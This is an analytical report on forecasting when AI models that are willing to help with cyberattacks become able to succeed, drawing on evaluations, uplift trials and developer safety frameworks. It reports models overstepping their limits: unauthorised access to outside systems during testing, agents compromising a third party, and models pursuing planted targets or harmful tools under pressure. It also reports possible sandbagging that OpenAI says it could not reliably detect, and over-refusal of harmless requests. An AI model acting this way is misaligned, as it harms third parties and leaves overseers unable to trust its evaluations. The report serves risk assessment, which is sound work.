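# Forecasting when AI models willing to help with cyberattacks become able to succeed

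## What does it mean for a model to be willing but unable?

A language model is willing but unable when it complies with a request to help attack a computer system but produces nothing that works. "Willing" here describes only the model's behaviour and doesn't imply intention. This combination was common until recently. For example, *Good News for Script Kiddies* (Jin, Fu and Li, 2025) tested several models that cooperated with nearly every request for attack code but failed every exercise in a rewritten set. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but where that training failed, the models' incompetence limited the damage and became an unplanned safety margin.

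The margin has shrunk quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks.

### From flaw to attack

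A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets somebody read or change data without permission, or stop a system from working. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw. A patch is the supplier's repair, usually a change to the code, according to *Vulnerabilities* from the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities get a number in a shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that different organisations can be sure they mean the same flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) let authorised organisations, often the affected product's supplier, assign the numbers. These organisations should assign one whether or not a fix exists, but they may not normally assign one to a flaw that nobody intends to make public. The catalogue, and any statistic based on it, therefore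 leaves out flaws that attackers or intelligence agencies have found and kept secret.

The CVE Program does not impose a single disclosure procedure. Usually, a researcher finds a flaw and tells the supplier privately, and the two agree on an embargo, a period in which they keep the flaw secret while the supplier writes a fix. On a coordinated date, the supplier releases the patch and the public learns of the flaw. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the patch, which is the slow part.

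Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a vulnerability as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was public. An n-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit after the patch is out, on machines whose owners have not yet installed it. Of 138 exploited vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023, the security firm Mandiant classed 97 as zero-days and 41 as n-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

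AI developers use "zero-day" a little differently. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic's own researchers, uses the term for any previously undiscovered flaw, whether or not anyone has used it in an attack. A model that "finds a zero-day" in this sense has done research, so adding such findings to Google's count of zero-days would be a mistake.

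An attack also takes more than a working exploit. Security analysts describe an attack as a kill chain, the sequence of steps from first scouting a target to the final damage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, recommends working out which steps are bottlenecks for an attacker and whether a model would ease them. AISI built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average but captured the network in only 3 of 10 attempts, so its reported success rate would depend heavily on whether testers count steps or captured networks.

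### Capability and propensity

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a capability roughly as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a tendency in its behaviour. Their example of an able but unwilling model is one that knows how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refrains. A willing but unable model is the reverse, in that it tends to help with a task such as a cyberattack but would not usually succeed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expect propensities to matter more and more, because limits on capability are ceasing to be what prevents dangerous behaviour.

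Test scores tend to mix willingness with ability. A model that produces broken code may have tried and failed, or its refusal training may have cut the attempt short. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) list this confusion among the common faults of propensity tests. In their experiments on harmless traits such as risk aversion, capability and propensity together predicted a model's behaviour better than either did alone.

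Before releasing Astra, the first model it judged to have reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability, OpenAI distinguished two kinds of propensity in *Path to Astra* (2026). One is the tendency to comply with a malicious user. The other is the tendency to take unauthorised action when no malicious user is involved, for instance by breaking into a neighbouring system because that is the quickest way to finish a task. The second kind has already caused real incidents. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that some of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during safety testing.

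Willingness to help criminals and willingness to cut corners for an honest employer need to be measured separately, since a model could refuse every criminal and still cut corners. To test for the second, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and placed tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Astra never went after those targets, whereas an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56% of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards.

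Researchers can measure this tendency in a model too weak to act on it. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models simulated tools, so the results did not depend on whether a model had the skill to do real harm. Each scenario offered two tools for the same job. The permitted one kept returning errors, and the other carried an explicit warning about the harm it would do. The researchers then added pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on their measure of choosing the harmful tool, across cyber, biological, chemical and self-replication scenarios. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool was given an innocent-sounding name but kept the same function and warnings. These are stress tests in which the permitted tool always failed, so the scores do not measure how often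 models misbehave in everyday use. They do show that a model can have a harmful tendency while it lacks the skill to act on it. Sehwag and colleagues also found that propensity was largely unrelated to general capability, which is a reason not to expect models to become more restrained simply by becoming more skilful.

### Compliance times success

For the malicious user, the relation between the two quantities is a product:

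probability of harm per request = probability of compliance × probability of success, given compliance

"Harm" here means only that the attacker gets the working result they asked for, regardless of what they do with it. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how many of 1,000 malicious requests end in harm.

| Success rate, given compliance | Harmful results if the model complies with 95% | Harmful results if it complies with 10% |
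|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 9.5 | 1 |
| 5% | 47.5 | 5 |
| 20% | 190 | 20 |
| 60% | 570 | 60 |

In the top row, a model that agrees to almost everything is as harmless as one that refuses almost everything, so a developer who judged refusal training by its effect on harm would conclude that the training had no effect. In the rows below, harm rises in proportion to the success rate. When that rate goes from 1% to 20%, harm increases twentyfold in both columns, even though the model's willingness hasn't changed.

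It is also possible to run the sum backwards. Suppose a developer was content with the 95% model at a 1% success rate, and the success rate then climbs to 50%. To hold harm where it was, compliance has to fall to 1.9%. Published improvements in refusal are large but not that large. On OpenAI's set of jailbreak tests, which use prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. If everything short of a refusal counts as compliance, that is a cut from 41% to 8.5%, nearly fivefold, and a fivefold rise in success would cancel it. (OpenAI does not rely on refusals alone, and adds classifiers and monitoring around the model.)

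The formula is exact only if its second factor is the success rate on requests the model agrees to. Evaluators usually take the compliance rate from one set of prompts and the success rate from another. Multiplying the two assumes that the requests a model agrees to are about as hard as the ones it refuses. If the model refuses mainly requests it could have fulfilled, the product overstates the danger. It understates the danger if the model refuses crude requests and helps with skilled, politely worded ones.

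### Why a low success rate protects less than it seems to

Even a model with a 5% success rate can give an attacker a good chance of success, because an attacker who fails can try again and usually needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5% per attempt, that chance is about 64% after 20 attempts and about 90% after 45.

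Attempts can be cheap. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times to look for flaws in the operating system OpenBSD and spent less than $20,000, or under $20 a run on average. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. For this reason, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a 2026 report on a joint testing exercise, suggests that testers consider pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, when a single success is enough.

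The weak point in the arithmetic is the assumption that attempts are independent. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example where the average success rate is 50%. If every task has a 50% success rate, at least one of two attempts succeeds 75% of the time. If half the tasks have a 90% success rate and the other half 10%, the average is the same, but at least one of two attempts succeeds only 59% of the time, because the tasks left over after the first attempt are mostly the hard ones. Real tasks look more like the second case. One AI agent in Huang's data solved 59.7% of 500 programming problems with a single attempt each. If attempts were independent, it would have solved about 97% within four attempts, but it solved 70.0%.

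Failed attempts can also make later ones less likely to succeed, if the agent carries its mistakes forward. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives a formula for this that uses one success rate for the first attempt and a lower one for the rest. If the first rate is 5% and the second is a hypothetical 2%, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 35%, compared with 64% if every attempt had a 5% chance. An attacker can avoid this loss by starting afresh each time.

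Uneven difficulty across vulnerabilities protects an individual target much better than it protects all targets taken together. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always succeeds on 5% of vulnerabilities and never on the rest. An attacker who uses it 20 times on one randomly chosen vulnerability still has only a 5% chance of success. But many attackers don't care whom they hit, and one who tries 20 different vulnerabilities once each has a 64% chance that at least one is among those the model can exploit.

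The risk of detection is a better protection. An attacker can test an exploit on a private copy of the software as often as they like, but failed attempts against a live network may set off alarms. AISI's test networks had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, so success rates on them do not account for this risk.

The same calculation applies to refusals. Suppose a model complies with 8.5% of malicious requests and succeeds at 60% of those (the 60% is invented). Each request then has about a 5% chance of success, and 20 independent requests again have roughly a 65% chance of producing at least one. But a developer can make refusals depend on one another across attempts, which it could never do with failures caused by incompetence. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher-risk and has widened its monitoring of them to take in more context. Twenty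 attempts from one such account are therefore much less likely to produce a success than twenty from unrelated, unmonitored accounts.

### The forecasting question

An inability argument is the claim that a model is safe to release because it cannot do the harmful task even if asked. It holds only near the top row of the table. Further down, safety has to depend on propensity safeguards (refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and restricted access). The forecaster therefore has to say at what success rate those safeguards must take over, and how long before that point developers need to start building them.

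The second part matters because safeguards take time to build. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cyber capability in February 2026 and strengthened its protections with each launch after that. It still had to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It also stopped some training for two weeks after agents compromised a third party's systems during an evaluation, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. After its own incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment as they happen, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Judging by OpenAI's account, the last stage of preparing safeguards takes weeks and depends on months of earlier work.

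The Frontier Model Forum reports that several developers' safety frameworks allow for this by setting tiered thresholds that trigger safeguards well before risk becomes intolerable. How early developers need to act depends on how fast the success rate grows. To use invented numbers again, if safeguards take six months to build, the success rate doubles every three months, and the highest rate a developer will accept is 20%, work has to begin when the rate reaches 5%. Because a 5% chance per attempt may already give an attacker who keeps trying better than even odds of succeeding at least once, the limit should be based on a realistic number of attempts rather than a single one.

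That calculation assumes smooth growth, which has not always happened. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate near 0% at developing exploits on its own. In one experiment with known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when they repeated the experiment. Only a month before publishing that result, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Performance can also jump between versions of the same model. A later version of Mythos Preview captured AISI's 32-step network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and completed a second network that no model had finished before. Ten attempts is a small sample, so some of that rise may be luck. But a developer who had planned to start work when the success rate reached 5% could have seen it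 go from well below that level to well above it between one test and the next.

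## How large was the gap between compliance and success, and how large is it now?

In the spring of 2025, the gap was nearly as wide as possible. On one set of rewritten exercises, OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated in 97% of its replies but never produced a working exploit. By the autumn of 2026, the best models succeeded at a sizeable share of much harder tasks, and developers had begun to restrict what these models would help with. The studies behind this comparison define compliance and success differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

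### Five teaching exercises

The 97% comes from Jin and colleagues, who took five exercises from SEED Labs, a collection of software security exercises built around known flaws. They prepared two versions of each program, one that was the original without its explanatory comments and another in which they replaced variable and function names with numbered placeholders, so that a model that had seen published solutions in training would have less to recognise.

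The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, a small version of Meta's Llama3, and two small "uncensored" models, Dolphin-Mistral and Dolphin-Phi. Because models often refuse at first or answer badly, they had GPT-4o read each answer and write the next request, for up to 15 rounds. The cooperation score is the share of replies in which the tested model helped. To score success, the researchers solved each exercise by hand, compared the model's final code with their own, and counted the errors that would stop the model's code from working. The error counts below are totals over the five exercises.

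| Model | Cooperative replies | Errors, original version | Errors, renamed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 8 | 8 |
| Llama3 | 27% | 13 | 15 |
| Dolphin-Mistral | 93% | 6 | 12 |
| Dolphin-Phi | 95% | 12 | 17 |

A few attempts on the original programs had no errors, but every attempt on the renamed ones had at least one. Dolphin-Mistral made twice as many errors once the names changed, which suggests that it had partly memorised the exercises. Memorisation can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4o made slightly fewer errors on the renamed programs.

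Llama3's score of 27% is the share of its replies that helped, so it does not mean that the model refused 73% of the exercises. An attacker who sends 15 requests at that rate gets about four helpful replies, and Jin and colleagues still got code from Llama3 to grade.

GPT-4o's failures were near misses, so the success score may understate how useful it was to attackers. It made six errors across five programs, one or two in each, which someone with training might well repair. A "script kiddie", an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's tools, probably could not. The models' incompetence therefore protected against novices better than against experts. A year later, near misses were still common on harder targets. *ExploitBench* (2026) divides the exploitation of flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into 16 measurable stages. In its tests, eight publicly available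 models routinely reached the flawed code and crashed the program, but did not reliably go on to run their own code. An unreleased model got further.

Failing all five exercises is weak evidence that a model's true success rate was near zero, because a model that could solve 45% of such exercises would still fail all five about one time in twenty. Pooling the models gives 25 failures in 25 attempts, which would be unlikely if the success rate were much above 11%. But GPT-4o is far stronger than Dolphin-Phi, which has only 2.7 billion parameters, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to what GPT-4o could do.

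The models tested were also out of date by the time the paper appeared. While Jin and colleagues were working, OpenAI released o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, both "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Jin and colleagues expected such models to do better and left them for later work. Their set-up also passed only text back and forth, so a model could not run its code, see it fail and try again. The result is good evidence that willing but unable models existed, but much weaker evidence about the best that AI could do in May 2025.

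### The gap before 2025

Meta's CyberSecEval series had found a similar gap earlier, using separate tests for compliance and exploitation. In the first edition, from December 2023, models complied with an average of 52% of requests for help with cyberattacks. In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) reported an average of 28% for a partly different set of models and attributed the drop to developers' safety training. As a side effect of that training, CodeLlama-70B refused 70% of a set of harmless requests that sounded suspicious.

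For the exploitation tests, Bhatt and colleagues generated small hacking puzzles at random so that no model could have memorised the answers. Most models scored zero on the puzzles about attacking a database, and GPT-4 scored 20%. Most also scored zero on a basic test of exploiting memory flaws. Compliance had nearly halved, but success was so rare that the drop can hardly have affected how many attackers ended up with a working exploit.

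The next edition, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), added a test with 62 volunteers from Meta, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices with other technical backgrounds. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge without AI, then an hour on a similar one with Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. With the model's help, the novices completed 22% more phases and the experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. No novice finished a challenge, with or without the model. Everyone used the model second, so practice may explain some of the novices' gain. Wan and colleagues also ran 85 simulated ransomware attacks with Llama 3 models working alone, and every attempt to use an exploit failed.

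An experiment from the same year had a very different result. An agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of publicly known flaws, while GPT-3.5 and open-source models exploited none, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). Wan and colleagues point out that the experimenters withheld their prompts and test set on ethical grounds, and that a critic, Rohlf, suspected that the agent simply applied exploits that were already public. If Rohlf was right, the agent was skilled at finding and using existing exploits, which would still help an attacker but would not carry over to flaws without a published exploit. Jin and colleagues renamed their programs to reduce a related problem, which is that models can recall memorised solutions.

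### How the questions shape both rates

Compliance rates depend heavily on how testers phrase their requests. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot partway through an attack. Each asks for help with one small technical step and leaves out the criminal purpose. GPT-4 complied with 99% of them. It complied with 68% when the researchers stated the purpose openly, and with only 13% of the blunter requests in HarmBench, an older test set. Compliance rates from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used similar prompts.

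On the neutral questions, GPT-4 gave correct answers 52% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 93% and answered 55% correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90% and answered 33% correctly. These scores are far above the zero in Jin and colleagues' study because the tasks were much smaller. A correct answer might be a single command rather than the complete exploit that Jin and colleagues required.

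Accuracy in this study appears to cover all 100 questions, including any that the model refused. If so, refusals already lower the accuracy figure, and multiplying it by the compliance rate would count them twice. Dividing accuracy by the compliance rate gives the success rate on questions the model agreed to answer, which is 59% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 53% for GPT-4 and 37% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda mainly argue that neither rate measures risk, because total harm also depends on how many attackers make requests and how much damage each success does. They expect attackers to adopt a tool if it cuts costs, lets them hit more targets, requires less skill or helps them avoid detection. Their cautionary example is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware. ChatGPT made fluent messages nearly free from November 2022,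 yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, probably because the difficulty of writing messages had not been limiting phishers. By the same reasoning, they rated chatbot help with hacking as only a moderate risk, since it sped up people who already knew the techniques but did not enable a complete novice to carry out an attack.

They also discuss the main objection to this view, which is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so testers should track all of them as an early warning. Another difficulty is that adoption depends on success, because few people use a tool that fails most of the time. Low success rates in 2023 and 2024 therefore partly explain low adoption in those years. By 2026, real-world use had begun to change. Anthropic analyzed malicious users of its models and found that the most technically sophisticated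 were no longer the only ones working across every stage of an attack.

### From advice to action

The view that AI could not get a novice through an attack held up fairly well for chatbots. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial that AISI commissioned from the research institute RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants of differing skill attempted three chains of hacking tasks. Half could use leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest had no AI. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The gains in completion were generally not statistically significant.

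The 18-point gain was not statistically significant, but it could still be real, and it would matter if it were. In a hypothetical trial with 40 novices in each group, about half of whom finish, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 points either way, so an 18-point gain could easily be luck. The novices' gains were largest on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as help with getting started, through basic skills or motivation, rather than a boost at every stage.

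A smaller study of models from mid-2025 also found a modest benefit. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Che, Poveda and colleagues had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second, task-by-task analysis estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen participant with AI code would outdo one without it, but the interval (46% to 72%) included 50%, which would mean no difference. The weaker participants gained most. Like the RAND trial, this study suggests that AI in 2025 helped unskilled people somewhat, mainly with the parts of an attack that a skilled person would find easy.

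RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, without the participants (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The participants had been given eight hours and had almost never solved the harder challenges. The researchers gave the agent instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when processes hung.

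The rerun used models that were some months newer, but it also replaced the chatbot with Claude Code. A person has to understand a chatbot's advice, type it in and correct it when it fails, whereas Claude Code runs commands, reads the results and continues on its own. A participant in the trial who misread good advice counted as a failure, and the rerun removed that source of failure. Separating the effect of better models from that of better tools would require another experiment, with the 2025 models working as agents or the 2026 models limited to chat.

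The two reports also measure different things. The trial compared people with and without AI, so it could estimate how much AI adds. The rerun had no control group and shows only that the software can solve the challenges. RAND's researchers operated the agent, and although they kept expertise out of their instructions, they knew that the challenges had solutions. Nor did every run begin from a clean start. In at least one case, a model made use of progress that a different model had left behind on the target, which saved it time and money. (Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding in its own right, since real attackers could exploit half-repaired systems in the same way.)

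Even so, these differences alone probably don't explain so large a change. For someone who wants the challenge solved, it doesn't matter whether the skill is theirs or the software's. Anthropic similarly reports that its engineers with no formal security training asked the stronger Mythos Preview in the evening to find a serious flaw and had a complete, working exploit by morning. But engineers at an AI company aren't typical novices, and the anecdote includes no success rate. The RAND challenges were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the target doesn't change and nobody defends it. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that such exercises may be close to useless for telling strong models apart, and that future tests need active defenders.

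### Did models become less willing?

Through 2025 and into 2026, refusals mostly slowed people down. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those, or about one in five participants with AI, needed three or more follow-up messages. Claude Code later solved every challenge, so refusals evidently did not stop it.

Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, tested refusal directly on eight models. They chose the websites of government, healthcare, power and transport organisations, where they think a model should always refuse. In one task, the agent had to examine a real site and plan a search for vulnerabilities, without attacking anything. Six models never refused, while GPT-5.2 refused 13% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B 4%.

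The conference abstract of *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* reports that six of eight models never refused to identify vulnerabilities in real systems. That figure is exact for the planning task. When the researchers asked models to test for flaws on real sites where they had mixed in deliberately flawed pages, three models never refused, three more refused at most 5% of the time, and GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time. Planning is the milder request, and accepting it is arguably right, since security professionals draw up such plans every day.

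It is more worrying that the refusals had so little to do with the target. In a simpler test, the site was a dummy with a real-looking address, and four of the eight models refused at least 99% of the time. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every request to test the dummy but never refused to test a real site. Of 800 runs on real sites with added flaws, only 18 ended with a model checking its surroundings and then refusing. Che and colleagues found much the same when they split requests into harmless-looking steps. Ten models rarely refused the steps, even where they recognised the danger when asked about it separately.

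Jones and colleagues multiplied skill by willingness, as the formula for harm does, but they call the result "utility" because security teams want it to be high. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a utility of 74% on simple demonstration sites. It refused 13% of requests, so its skill, the share of exercises it solved, must have been about 85%. In Jin and colleagues' study a year earlier, the best models were similarly willing but solved none of the exercises, which were also simple.

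### Which half of the product moved

Rising success rates account for nearly all of the change in the gap up to the spring of 2026. The cleanest evidence comes from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which recorded refusals and successes on the same tasks. It gave agents 898 real vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers the flaw, and allowed two hours to turn each one into a working exploit. Access programmes for approved researchers let the team run models without the developers' usual filters. GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks, so it complied with 96%, almost exactly GPT-4o's rate in Jin and colleagues' study. It succeeded on 54 of the 898 tasks (6%), while GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 (13%) and Mythos Preview on 157 (17%).

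These tasks are much harder than the teaching exercises, so the rise from zero understates the improvement. Some of the flaws may also be impossible to exploit, in which case no model could reach 100%. But Wang and colleagues had switched off defences that real systems normally have. With the defences back on, Mythos Preview could still exploit 45 of the 157 flaws it had exploited without them. Claude Opus 4.6, another recent model, solved all of RAND's challenges but exploited only 15 of the 898 flaws.

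Compliance fell later, mainly because developers added safeguards around their models. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters and made no special effort to get past them, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before it had taken any action in 88% of cases. In the rest it made no progress towards an exploit, so its successes fell from 120 to none. According to the *Cyber Weapon Index*, a ranking of models by offensive skill from the consultancy Booz Allen, by late October 2026 every US developer of leading models that it tested restricted autonomous attacks in some way, through refusals, screening or special authorisation. Booz Allen adds that these controls still leave capabilities that an attacker could use, such as finding vulnerabilities.

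Since then, compliance has fallen and success has risen. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test on real software and hardware, success on the easiest challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. That 4.5-fold rise almost cancels the nearly fivefold drop in compliance between the same two models on OpenAI's own jailbreak tests. Success rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, so by the same arithmetic, harm per request on these challenges fell by more than half. This calculation is rough because compliance and success were measured on different tasks. It also applies only where OpenAI controls access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters, so for these models there is much less to offset a rise in success.

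## When does inability stop counting as a safeguard?

A model's inability stops counting as a safeguard when its developer can no longer show that the model would fail. For OpenAI this happened twice in 2026, in February for one level of danger and in August for a higher one. OpenAI had written in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, that "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy, and warned that this would soon change.

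### The argument step by step

Researchers at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI set out the inability argument in detail in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

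Goemans and colleagues chose to argue from inability because it is the simplest claim a developer can make. If a model can do the harmful task, its developer has to argue instead that safeguards prevent it from doing so, or that the model will reliably behave well.

The argument starts from the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. It first separates conventional attacks from new kinds of attack that AI might make possible. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target, and tests whether the AI model can help with at least the easiest ones. If it can't, it is unlikely to help with harder ones.

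Nobody can list attacks that don't exist yet, so to guard against them the developer has to rely on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could occur before the developer responds, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The developer of an open-weight model could not withdraw it, because other people would have copies.

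In one branch of the template, the developer argues that the model cannot raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a higher tier of attacker, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer uses two sets of capture-the-flag exercises as proxies for real attacks, one on finding flaws and the other on exploiting them. To set a limit, it estimates how well non-experts and apprentices do on the exercises with only an internet search. It then measures how well non-experts do with the model, and how well the model does alone as an agent.

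In a hypothetical example, non-experts solve 10% of the exploitation exercises and apprentices solve 30%. If non-experts with the model solve 18% and the model alone solves 22%, neither has reached apprentice level. The developer can conclude that this risk model is no cause for concern if results are similar on the other set and there is evidence that the exercises adequately represent real infrastructure. If either score were 35%, the developer could no longer make this argument. That score wouldn't prove that the model is dangerous, though, because a model might pass the exercises and still fail against a real target.

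Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, but suggest that developers could attach probabilities. This branch depends on at least six judgements: that the developer chose the right risk models, that the exercises resemble the threat, that the limit is in the right place, that the tests cover the ways attackers would use the model, that the results are accurate, and that testers got the best performance the model can give. If a developer is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 74% sure of all six.

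### What defeats the argument

The exercises may miss the real threat. Testers under commercial pressure have a reason to pick tasks that the model fails, and scores on separate skills may not show what the model can do when it combines them. Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that their template measures whether a model makes attackers more skilled, but not whether it lets them attack more often. A model that helped a competent criminal hit ten times as many targets, without making anyone more skilled, could pass every test in the branch above.

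A model may also score too low because testers put too little effort into drawing out what it can do. Goemans and colleagues recommend repeatedly improving the prompts and tools and training the model further until the gains become small. Refusals can lower a score too, so OpenAI plans its capability tests around a version of the model that almost never refuses.

Even thorough tests go out of date, because people find better tools for a model after its release and can spend more on running it. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A developer can also set a lower limit to allow for later gains. If the developer in the example had set its limit at 20% instead of 30%, the model's 22% would already have been too high for the developer to count inability as a safeguard.

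In other industries, engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains. An inability argument for AI needs especially frequent updates. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025).

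Finally, a model might underperform on purpose. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely in 2024, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says OpenAI now believes it could not reliably catch Astra doing so.

### The developers' thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks use capability thresholds to decide when the inability argument no longer suffices. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model below every threshold is acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to severe risks. Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI has two thresholds for cyber capability and Google DeepMind has one.

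| Threshold | Definition | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI: Critical | With tools, the model can develop zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls to a Critical standard |
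| Google DeepMind: Cyber uplift level 1 | The model helps enough with "high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | A safety case and internal approval before outside release, and a recommended level of security for the model's parameters |

OpenAI's definitions describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind's assessors therefore also have to judge how attackers would use the model and how much damage would follow. The company also sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches the level. If a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the level, the company may adjust the threshold.

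OpenAI's thresholds are only loosely connected to an amount of damage. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Yet it defines its highest cyber tier in almost the same words that the *Preparedness Framework* uses for Critical. This suggests that OpenAI chose abilities that seemed alarming rather than working backwards from a particular level of harm.

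Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2025 versions listed cyber operations as a capability to keep investigating but set no formal threshold for them, so a model's hacking skill did not automatically trigger stronger safeguards.

### How OpenAI crossed its thresholds

Axios reported that OpenAI was already planning in December 2025 as though each new model could reach the High threshold. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first launch that the company treated as High, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks and described its approach as precautionary. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful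 and wrote that the model "hits" High.

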